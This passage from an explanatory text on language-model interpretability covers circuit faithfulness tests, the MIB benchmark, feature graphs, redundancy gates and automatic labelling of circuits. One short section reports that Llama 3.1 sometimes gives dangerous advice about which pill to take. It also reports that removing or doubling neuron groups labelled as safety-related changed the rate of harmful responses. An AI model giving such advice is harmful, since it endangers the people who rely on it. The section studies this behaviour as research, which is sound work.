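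Ablating with values from individual counterfactual prompts also gave lower scores than ablating with average values. Scores were lower too when ablating at every token position instead of only the positions outside the circuit. Averaging over more prompts raised the score.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so comparing the averages gives a faithfulness of 100 per cent. But the circuit recovers 75 per cent on the first prompt and 300 per cent on the second, which average 187.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues compared the averages. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gave substantially higher scores, with a few prompts in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match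 the model on average while matching it poorly on many individual prompts.

Two other published circuits were also sensitive to the method:

| Circuit | Original test | Result with a different test |
|---|---|---|
| Completing Python documentation in a four-layer model | 58% correct, compared with 56% for the full model, when replacing heads with counterfactual values | Much lower when replacing edges instead |
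| Naming an athlete's sport in Pythia-2.8B | Edges replaced with average values | 0% correct with counterfactual values |

The sports circuit's result of zero is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the counterfactual prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the replaced edges favoured a wrong answer. When edges are replaced with average values instead, even a fully ablated model gets about a third of the answers right, because there are only three sports to choose from. The researchers who found the circuit were also trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not everything it needs to produce the answer.

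Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, so there is no single correct circuit for a set of prompts. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what share of the letters so far are "x". One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under counterfactual ablation, which replaces it with identical information.

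In Conmy and colleagues' tests, ACDC did badly on the compiled models with counterfactual values because they compared its circuits with a "correct" circuit based on zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues based the correct circuit on counterfactual ablation instead, and adapted the other algorithms to work on edges, all three algorithms they tested recovered it perfectly.

The choice of test often determines whether upstream features that represent general context, such as the expectation of a name, count as part of the circuit. Neither result is wrong, but a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without the details of the test.

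### A shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) fixes these choices so that researchers can compare methods. Its circuit track covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four types of task: the Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions. Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual partner, and the final scores come from a private test set.

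Each method produces circuits of different sizes, starting with 0.1 per cent of the model's edges. The benchmark combines their faithfulness into two scores. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. It rewards finding components that help the model give the right answer. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, and 0 is best. It rewards matching the model's behaviour, including the parts that oppose the right answer.

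The table shows results for the Mary-and-John task from MIB and from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a competition based on it:

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
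| EAP-IG, blending activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In the original comparison, EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across the tasks. The hybrid ensemble, which averages scores from three kinds of edge attribution and from edge pruning, later improved on EAP-IG's CPR in the competition. Methods that scored whole nodes generally did worse, because including a node brings in all its outgoing edges.

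Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5. It is so slow that the benchmark used fewer examples for it, which may explain part of the result. But patching also measures each edge separately, while a circuit test removes many edges together, so accurate effects for single edges don't guarantee a good circuit. In a small model trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked the correct edges worse than a random ordering did.

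Attribution scores can also vary with the prompts used. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the training prompts. For GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task, 9.1 per cent of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. For Qwen-2.5 on the multiple-choice task, the figure was 6.5 per cent. Filtering out edges with unstable signs improved CPR on all six combinations of model and task in their validation tests.

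Researchers replaced the usual greedy selection of edges with an optimiser that finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. The totals rose significantly, but faithfulness hardly improved. For GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task, CMD, which is lower for more faithful circuits, fell only from 0.041 to 0.037, and for Gemma-2 it increased. The main weakness therefore seems to be in the scores, not in the method of selecting edges.

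By September 2026, a newer method led the benchmark. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a single ranking of edges by training it on circuits of randomly chosen sizes. Its average CPR on the official leaderboard was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and it led for every combination of model and task, by 46 to 343 per cent.

A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. This is presumably because they leave out components that oppose that answer, as the circuit of U and D did in the three-feature network.

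CPR also depends mostly on large circuits, because the benchmark measures circuit size on a linear scale. Circuits with more than half of the model's edges cover half of that scale, and even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from this range, where its faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1. The creators of the new method therefore added a score called *compactness*, which measures how often a circuit still prefers the right answer and gives much more weight to small circuits. The method's lead over integrated gradients was much less clear on this score, since it was either ahead or close behind depending on the units that made up the circuit.

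They also found that the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as the new method did, but ranked MLP layers very differently. This disagreement matters especially when tracing influence upstream, because much of the processing between an early feature and the output happens in MLP layers.

The official circuit scores are averaged over many prompts and apply to attention heads and whole MLP layers. They are useful for choosing an attribution method, but they don't measure whether an attribution graph of features is correct for a single prompt.

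### Stringing together features from separate layers

A circuit can pass a numerical test without explaining anything. An attempt to replicate the feature-circuit method of Marks and colleagues in GPT-2 small applied a stricter standard than numerical tests. The goal was to explain individual predictions completely, with each feature and edge making the reason for the output clearer.

The replication covered five prompts, including "Copyright (C" and "To be or not to be, that is the". The feature with the strongest effect on the prediction clearly promoted the model's most likely token in only two of the five prompts. It promoted a closing bracket in one and "question" in the other.

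For each of these two features, the replication traced the strongest upstream input from each of three earlier parts of the model. In both cases, two of the three inputs had no clear meaning. The third was the same feature both times and seemed to relate to casual exclamations, which doesn't explain a closing bracket or a line from *Hamlet*. Some individual features and ablations made sense, but the edges together didn't form an explanation.

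The replication concluded that SAEs trained separately on each part of a model are too local to form complete explanations when combined. It cited Anthropic's account of addition as evidence that cross-layer dictionaries can do better. This is plausible because cross-layer transcoders have shorter paths and higher replacement scores.

But the comparison can't show that the cross-layer design is responsible, because the addition study also used a more capable model, transcoders instead of SAEs, and features that people had grouped by hand. Addition is also unusually easy to interpret, since researchers can check a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some features when they relied on ordinary text examples. Cross-layer and ordinary transcoders also predicted the direction of changes about equally well, so a clearer graph isn't necessarily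 more accurate.

Neuron circuits have no reconstruction errors. In their work on Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues evaluated the finished circuits on the original model instead of the linearised version used for attribution. But in the Dallas example they could interpret only a small fraction of the circuit's neurons, so their account didn't meet the replication's standard of a complete explanation either.

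The negative result covers only five prompts, one small model, and the strongest features at each step. Several weaker features together might have explained what the strongest ones did not. The result is good evidence that readable features don't automatically produce readable circuits, but weak evidence that SAE circuits can never explain a prediction.

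## What a traced circuit does and does not allow one to conclude

Even if every edge in a graph is correct and confirmed by experiments, one cannot conclude that a feature affects everything downstream of it. A can affect D, and D can affect the output, without A affecting the output.

### Effects that stop partway along a chain

In a hypothetical network, feature A has an activation of 1, and a later feature D equals 2 + A. The network outputs 1 when D is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise.

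| Change | A | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Remove A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Remove D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing A changes D, and removing D changes the output, but removing A doesn't change the output because D stays above the threshold. Setting A to −1 does switch the output off, so strong steering seems to confirm the whole chain.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder, since it caused the danger as well as prompting the escape. Similarly, if a feature's direct and mediated effects on an output cancel out, removing the feature leaves the output unchanged.

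Mueller cites two conditions that together guarantee that if A affects B and B affects C, then A affects C. A must be able to bring B to every value B can take, and every route from A to C must pass through B. The invented network fails the first condition, because removing A can't lower D below 2. The hiker example fails the second, because the boulder also threatens the hiker directly.

Features will rarely meet both conditions, because many features feed into each later one and the number of routes grows quickly with depth. Mueller therefore recommends treating each edge as a claim about only the two nodes it connects, unless the edge weights already measure influence on the output, as they do in the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues.

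Keeping only nodes that change the output when ablated would avoid the problem, but it would also remove upstream features that explain how later ones arise. Marks and colleagues found a circuit for counting upwards in Pythia-70M. An important feature in it promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the graph led to that feature. Mueller reran the method with the feature's activation as the metric instead of a logit difference. The new graph had features for specific numbers in the earliest layer, then features for lists of numbers in any order, then features for increasing sequences.

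The new graph also showed that the feature responds mainly to sequences of numbers. However, the graph included features for a citation format that happened to be common in the sample and may have little to do with counting. Mueller suggests using more varied text to filter out such features, and testing the circuit on controlled variations of the original prompts.

### Redundant features and logic gates

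Ablating one feature at a time misses redundant features. If either P or Q is enough to activate a later feature, ablating only one of them leaves the later feature active. Ablating both would reveal their role, but a large graph has too many combinations of features to test them all.

Backup components, such as those behind the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues observed, are easier to find than active components that are fully redundant. Researchers can keep a known component ablated and look for others that start to matter. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of fully redundant active components in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, each usually contributes measurably to it.

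In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues looked for redundancy by sorting connections into three types of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an additive gate sums them. In the simple versions below, P and Q are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the counterfactual prompt.

| Gate | Output | Change when P is removed from the clean run (noising) | Change when P alone is restored in the counterfactual run (denoising) |
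|---|---|---|---|
| AND | P × Q | 1 | 0 |
| OR | P + Q − P × Q | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | (P + Q) ÷ 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Noising misses the inputs of OR gates and denoising misses those of AND gates, so Chen and colleagues build two circuits, one with each kind of patching. They classify an edge as AND if it is only in the noising circuit, OR if it is only in the denoising circuit, and additive if it is in both. The two circuits need to be about the same size, because a much larger one will contain additive edges that the other leaves out, which the method will misclassify as AND or OR.

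Chen and colleagues tested AND, OR and additive gates in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same node. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing a single edge had little effect. For additive gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR result follows partly from the classification method, because they classify an edge as OR only if noising has failed to find it.

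In a more independent test on three tasks, removing a whole circuit found with both kinds of patching damaged the model's performance more than removing one of the same size found with noising alone. Using both kinds also made the circuits more repeatable. With edge pruning on the Mary-and-John task, two 5,000-edge noising circuits from different random starts differed by about 510 more edges, on average, than two combined circuits did. A noising circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate, and chance can determine which one it keeps.

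The gates also matched what earlier researchers had found about this task. AND gates usually combined attention heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function. But three types of gate can't describe every interaction. An exclusive-or gate, which is on when exactly one input is on, would respond to both kinds of patching and so look additive.

### Contribution is not dependence

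One reply to the redundancy problem is that attribution, unlike ablation, doesn't require removing anything, so it can credit both P and Q even when neither is needed on its own. This is true of the edges in an attribution graph. If P and Q each add 3 to the input of a feature with a threshold of 2, both edges have a weight of 3, although the feature would stay active if only one of them were removed.

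Simple gradient scores can miss the inputs of an OR gate. In the gate above, the slope with respect to P is 1 − Q, which is zero on the clean prompt. Chen and colleagues found that edge attribution patching, which uses such slopes, misses the inputs of OR gates entirely when it estimates the effects of noising. ACDC and edge pruning usually find some of them.

Averaging the gradient while P and Q fall to zero together finds both redundant features, giving each a score of 0.5. But each also scores 0.5 in the AND gate and in the additive gate, so the score doesn't show that P and Q are redundant.

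A feature can also contribute to an output that doesn't depend on it. In the network with A and D, A supplies a third of D's activation. If another feature supplies the rest, A has an influence of 0.33 on the output, but removing A doesn't change the output. Attribution is therefore a good way to find candidate features, and ablating them separately and together shows which ones the output depends on.

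### Labelling and grouping features

Even when a graph's connections are right, people still have to interpret its features. Ameisen and colleagues find it fairly easy to label early features that respond to particular words and late features that promote particular words. Middle-layer features are harder to label, and doing so may also require looking at their connections. The researchers sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

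How the researchers group features into supernodes depends on the claim they want to illustrate. They may group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar connections. They generally want the features in a group to excite one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. None of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

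How features are grouped, and which ones are left out of a diagram, affects the explanation. Suppose two features respond to the same word, but one raises the answer's logit by 3 and the other lowers it by 2. Separate nodes show a conflict inside the model, while a single node with a net effect of +1 looks like weak support for the answer. The published diagrams also leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features indicating that a prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether the parts in a diagram are enough to produce the answer, so a diagram shouldn't be taken for a complete mechanism.

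### Parallel routes in 36 + 59

To check their labels for addition features, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and one for last digits appears as a regular grid.

For "calc: 36+59=", the graph has three main routes:

| Route | Example of a feature on it | What it contributes |
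|---|---|---|
| Last digit | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |
| Medium precision | The sum is near 92 | A fairly narrow range for the answer |
| Low precision | One number is near 30 | A rough size for the answer |

Late features combine these routes to detect sums ending in 95 and promote the answer. Almost no feature represents the full solution before the last few layers.

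The interventions described earlier supported the separation between last digit and size. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6 and ends in 9", the model's predictions spread over a range of about five numbers, as expected if it still had information about the approximate size but not the last digit.

The researchers first mislabelled one of these features. Its top examples in ordinary text were often followed by a sum ending in 5, so they thought it detected such sums. The plot showed that it detects only the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. The wrong label would have predicted activity on 1,000 of the 10,000 sums, while the right one covers only 200. The wrong label would also have hidden a step, because the features for sums ending in 5 come later and receive input from features for several such pairs, including 7 and 8.

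Nobody can list every possible input for a feature about refusals or unknown people, so similar mistakes about such a feature would be harder to notice. The two "green" features also had similar top examples but different effects.

### From one prompt to a general claim

A graph for 36 + 59 supports a claim about that prompt only. To study two-digit addition more generally, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the virtual weights between features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. Most of these connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the circuit in the graph. This is good evidence about how the transcoder represents two-digit sums in one format, but it doesn't cover larger numbers, sums written in words, or connections through attention heads.

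Claims about a behaviour are harder to support when different prompts activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Features seemed to become more specific as the dictionary grew, so larger dictionaries may make the problem worse. A group labelled "say 'during'" can therefore contain different features on each prompt, and testing the group on one prompt gives little evidence about the groups on other prompts.

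A circuit description from one model may not hold for another. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ADAG, an automated system for describing circuits, to compare how two models name the capital of the state containing a given city. When they removed a group of neurons that promotes capital cities in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the most likely answer changed from "Austin" to "Texas" for Dallas, and from "Sacramento" to "California" for Los Angeles. Qwen3 32B had different groups. Removing one that mainly promotes capitals beginning with S, such as Sacramento, reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100 per cent to 1 per cent. Both models use general and state-specific groups, but a description of one wouldn't have predicted the effects in the other.

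### Describing graphs automatically

Labelling and grouping the features in one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, so several groups have tried to automate the work. One such method, ADAG, starts with a neuron circuit and describes each neuron by how much each prompt token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output token. These measurements can capture effects that are missed by looking only at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. Beyond the first three layers of Llama 3.1, the eight preceding tokens were not enough to explain a neuron's activation.

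The system puts two neurons in the same group only if they are similar in both ways. With 16 groups on the capitals task, only 0.1 per cent of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on all the likely answers. A standard clustering method had 14.4 per cent, so ignoring this requirement does mix neurons with opposite effects. Researchers still have to choose the number of groups, and Arora and colleagues used between 20 and 256.

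A language model then describes each group, and a second model tries to predict the group's measurements from the description. For eight groups that people had picked out in the Dallas circuit, the average correlations between predicted and real measurements were:

| Description of | Written by a person | Written by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that activate the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
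| Output tokens it affects | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison favours the language model, which got to keep the best of 20 attempts as judged by the same score.

A description can predict these measurements and still mislead about behaviour. Arora and colleagues traced a prompt in which a rushed user has forgotten which of five pills to take, and Llama 3.1 sometimes gives dangerous advice. They then removed or doubled each group and had another model judge 50 responses:

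| Group's automatic label | Harmful responses when removed | Harmful responses when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| No group changed | 28% | 28% |
| "pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| "medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |
| "safety refusal trigger" | 28% | 66% |

Only the first of the three groups behaves as its label suggests. Removing "safety deflection" made the model safer, and doubling a supposed trigger for refusals made it more dangerous. This may be because the labels describe effects on the first token of the response, while the test measured the safety of whole responses.

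On addition, ADAG found groups for features such as even sums and sums near 42. For 18 + 24, removing or doubling any one of the 57 groups in the circuit left 42 as the most likely answer, with a probability of at least 70 per cent. Removing a group for even sums still raised the probabilities of 41 and 43, to 2.8 and 1.5 per cent, which fits its label. Several routes seem to contribute to the answer, and no single one is needed to keep it the most likely.

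*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method. A language model describes each feature from five examples and the tokens it promotes, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about 3 to 6 cents for a small graph. The method was tested on 100 questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its state or country. In 97 of them, it found a group for the state or country, which the question doesn't name. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features that were in the graph. Suppressing these groups generally made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

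This is a strong result on a well-understood task, but the labelling model's input also included the prompt and the likely answers, which might have biased it toward finding the expected step. The interventions reduce this concern. A more basic limitation is that the method ignores edges, layers and token positions, so two graphs with the same features connected differently would get essentially the same description.

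Patel and colleagues also tested whether the groups were coherent by asking a model to pick out a group's member from ten features. The model succeeded 83 per cent of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, and 67 per cent for the human groups. But on about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names describing a step in the arithmetic. Most named digits or symbols in the prompt. These groups still scored 87 per cent on the same kind of test, so high coherence doesn't mean the groups explain the computation.

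*Probe prompting*, a method from 2025, tests each feature by running the model on extra prompts related to the original one. A feature that responds to "Dallas" in every sentence containing the word probably represents the city, while one that responds to "Dallas" in some sentences and to "is" in others needs a different label. The method groups features that behave alike across the prompts. The extra prompts can correct a label based on a few top examples, but the groups depend on which concepts someone thought to test, and similar behaviour doesn't show that the features have the same effect on the answer.

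Automatic descriptions may be most useful for finding graphs worth a closer look. Patel and colleagues described 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model select ten, and found two interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the prompt doesn't mention water, and the model went on to name a river. This suggests that the model was planning ahead, but they didn't test this with an intervention.

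### What an edge, a path and a tested path support

The last-digit route in 36 + 59 shows how far each kind of evidence goes:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An edge | On this prompt, features for a number ending in 6 add to the input of the "6 and 9" features in the replacement model | Whether the answer depends on this |
| A path of edges | The last digit of 36 may affect the answer through the "6 and 9" features | Whether the effect carries through in the real model |
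| A path tested by intervention | On this prompt, reversing the "ends in 6" features weakens later features on the route and changes the answer | Whether setting them to zero would be enough, whether there are other routes, and whether other sums work the same way |

The test in the last row doesn't show that the effect on the answer passes through the "6 and 9" features, because the answer and those features could change for separate reasons. To check this, researchers can reverse the "ends in 6" features again while holding the "6 and 9" features at their ordinary values. If the answer no longer changes, the effect depends on the change in the "6 and 9" features. If it still changes, the "ends in 6" features can also affect it by another route.
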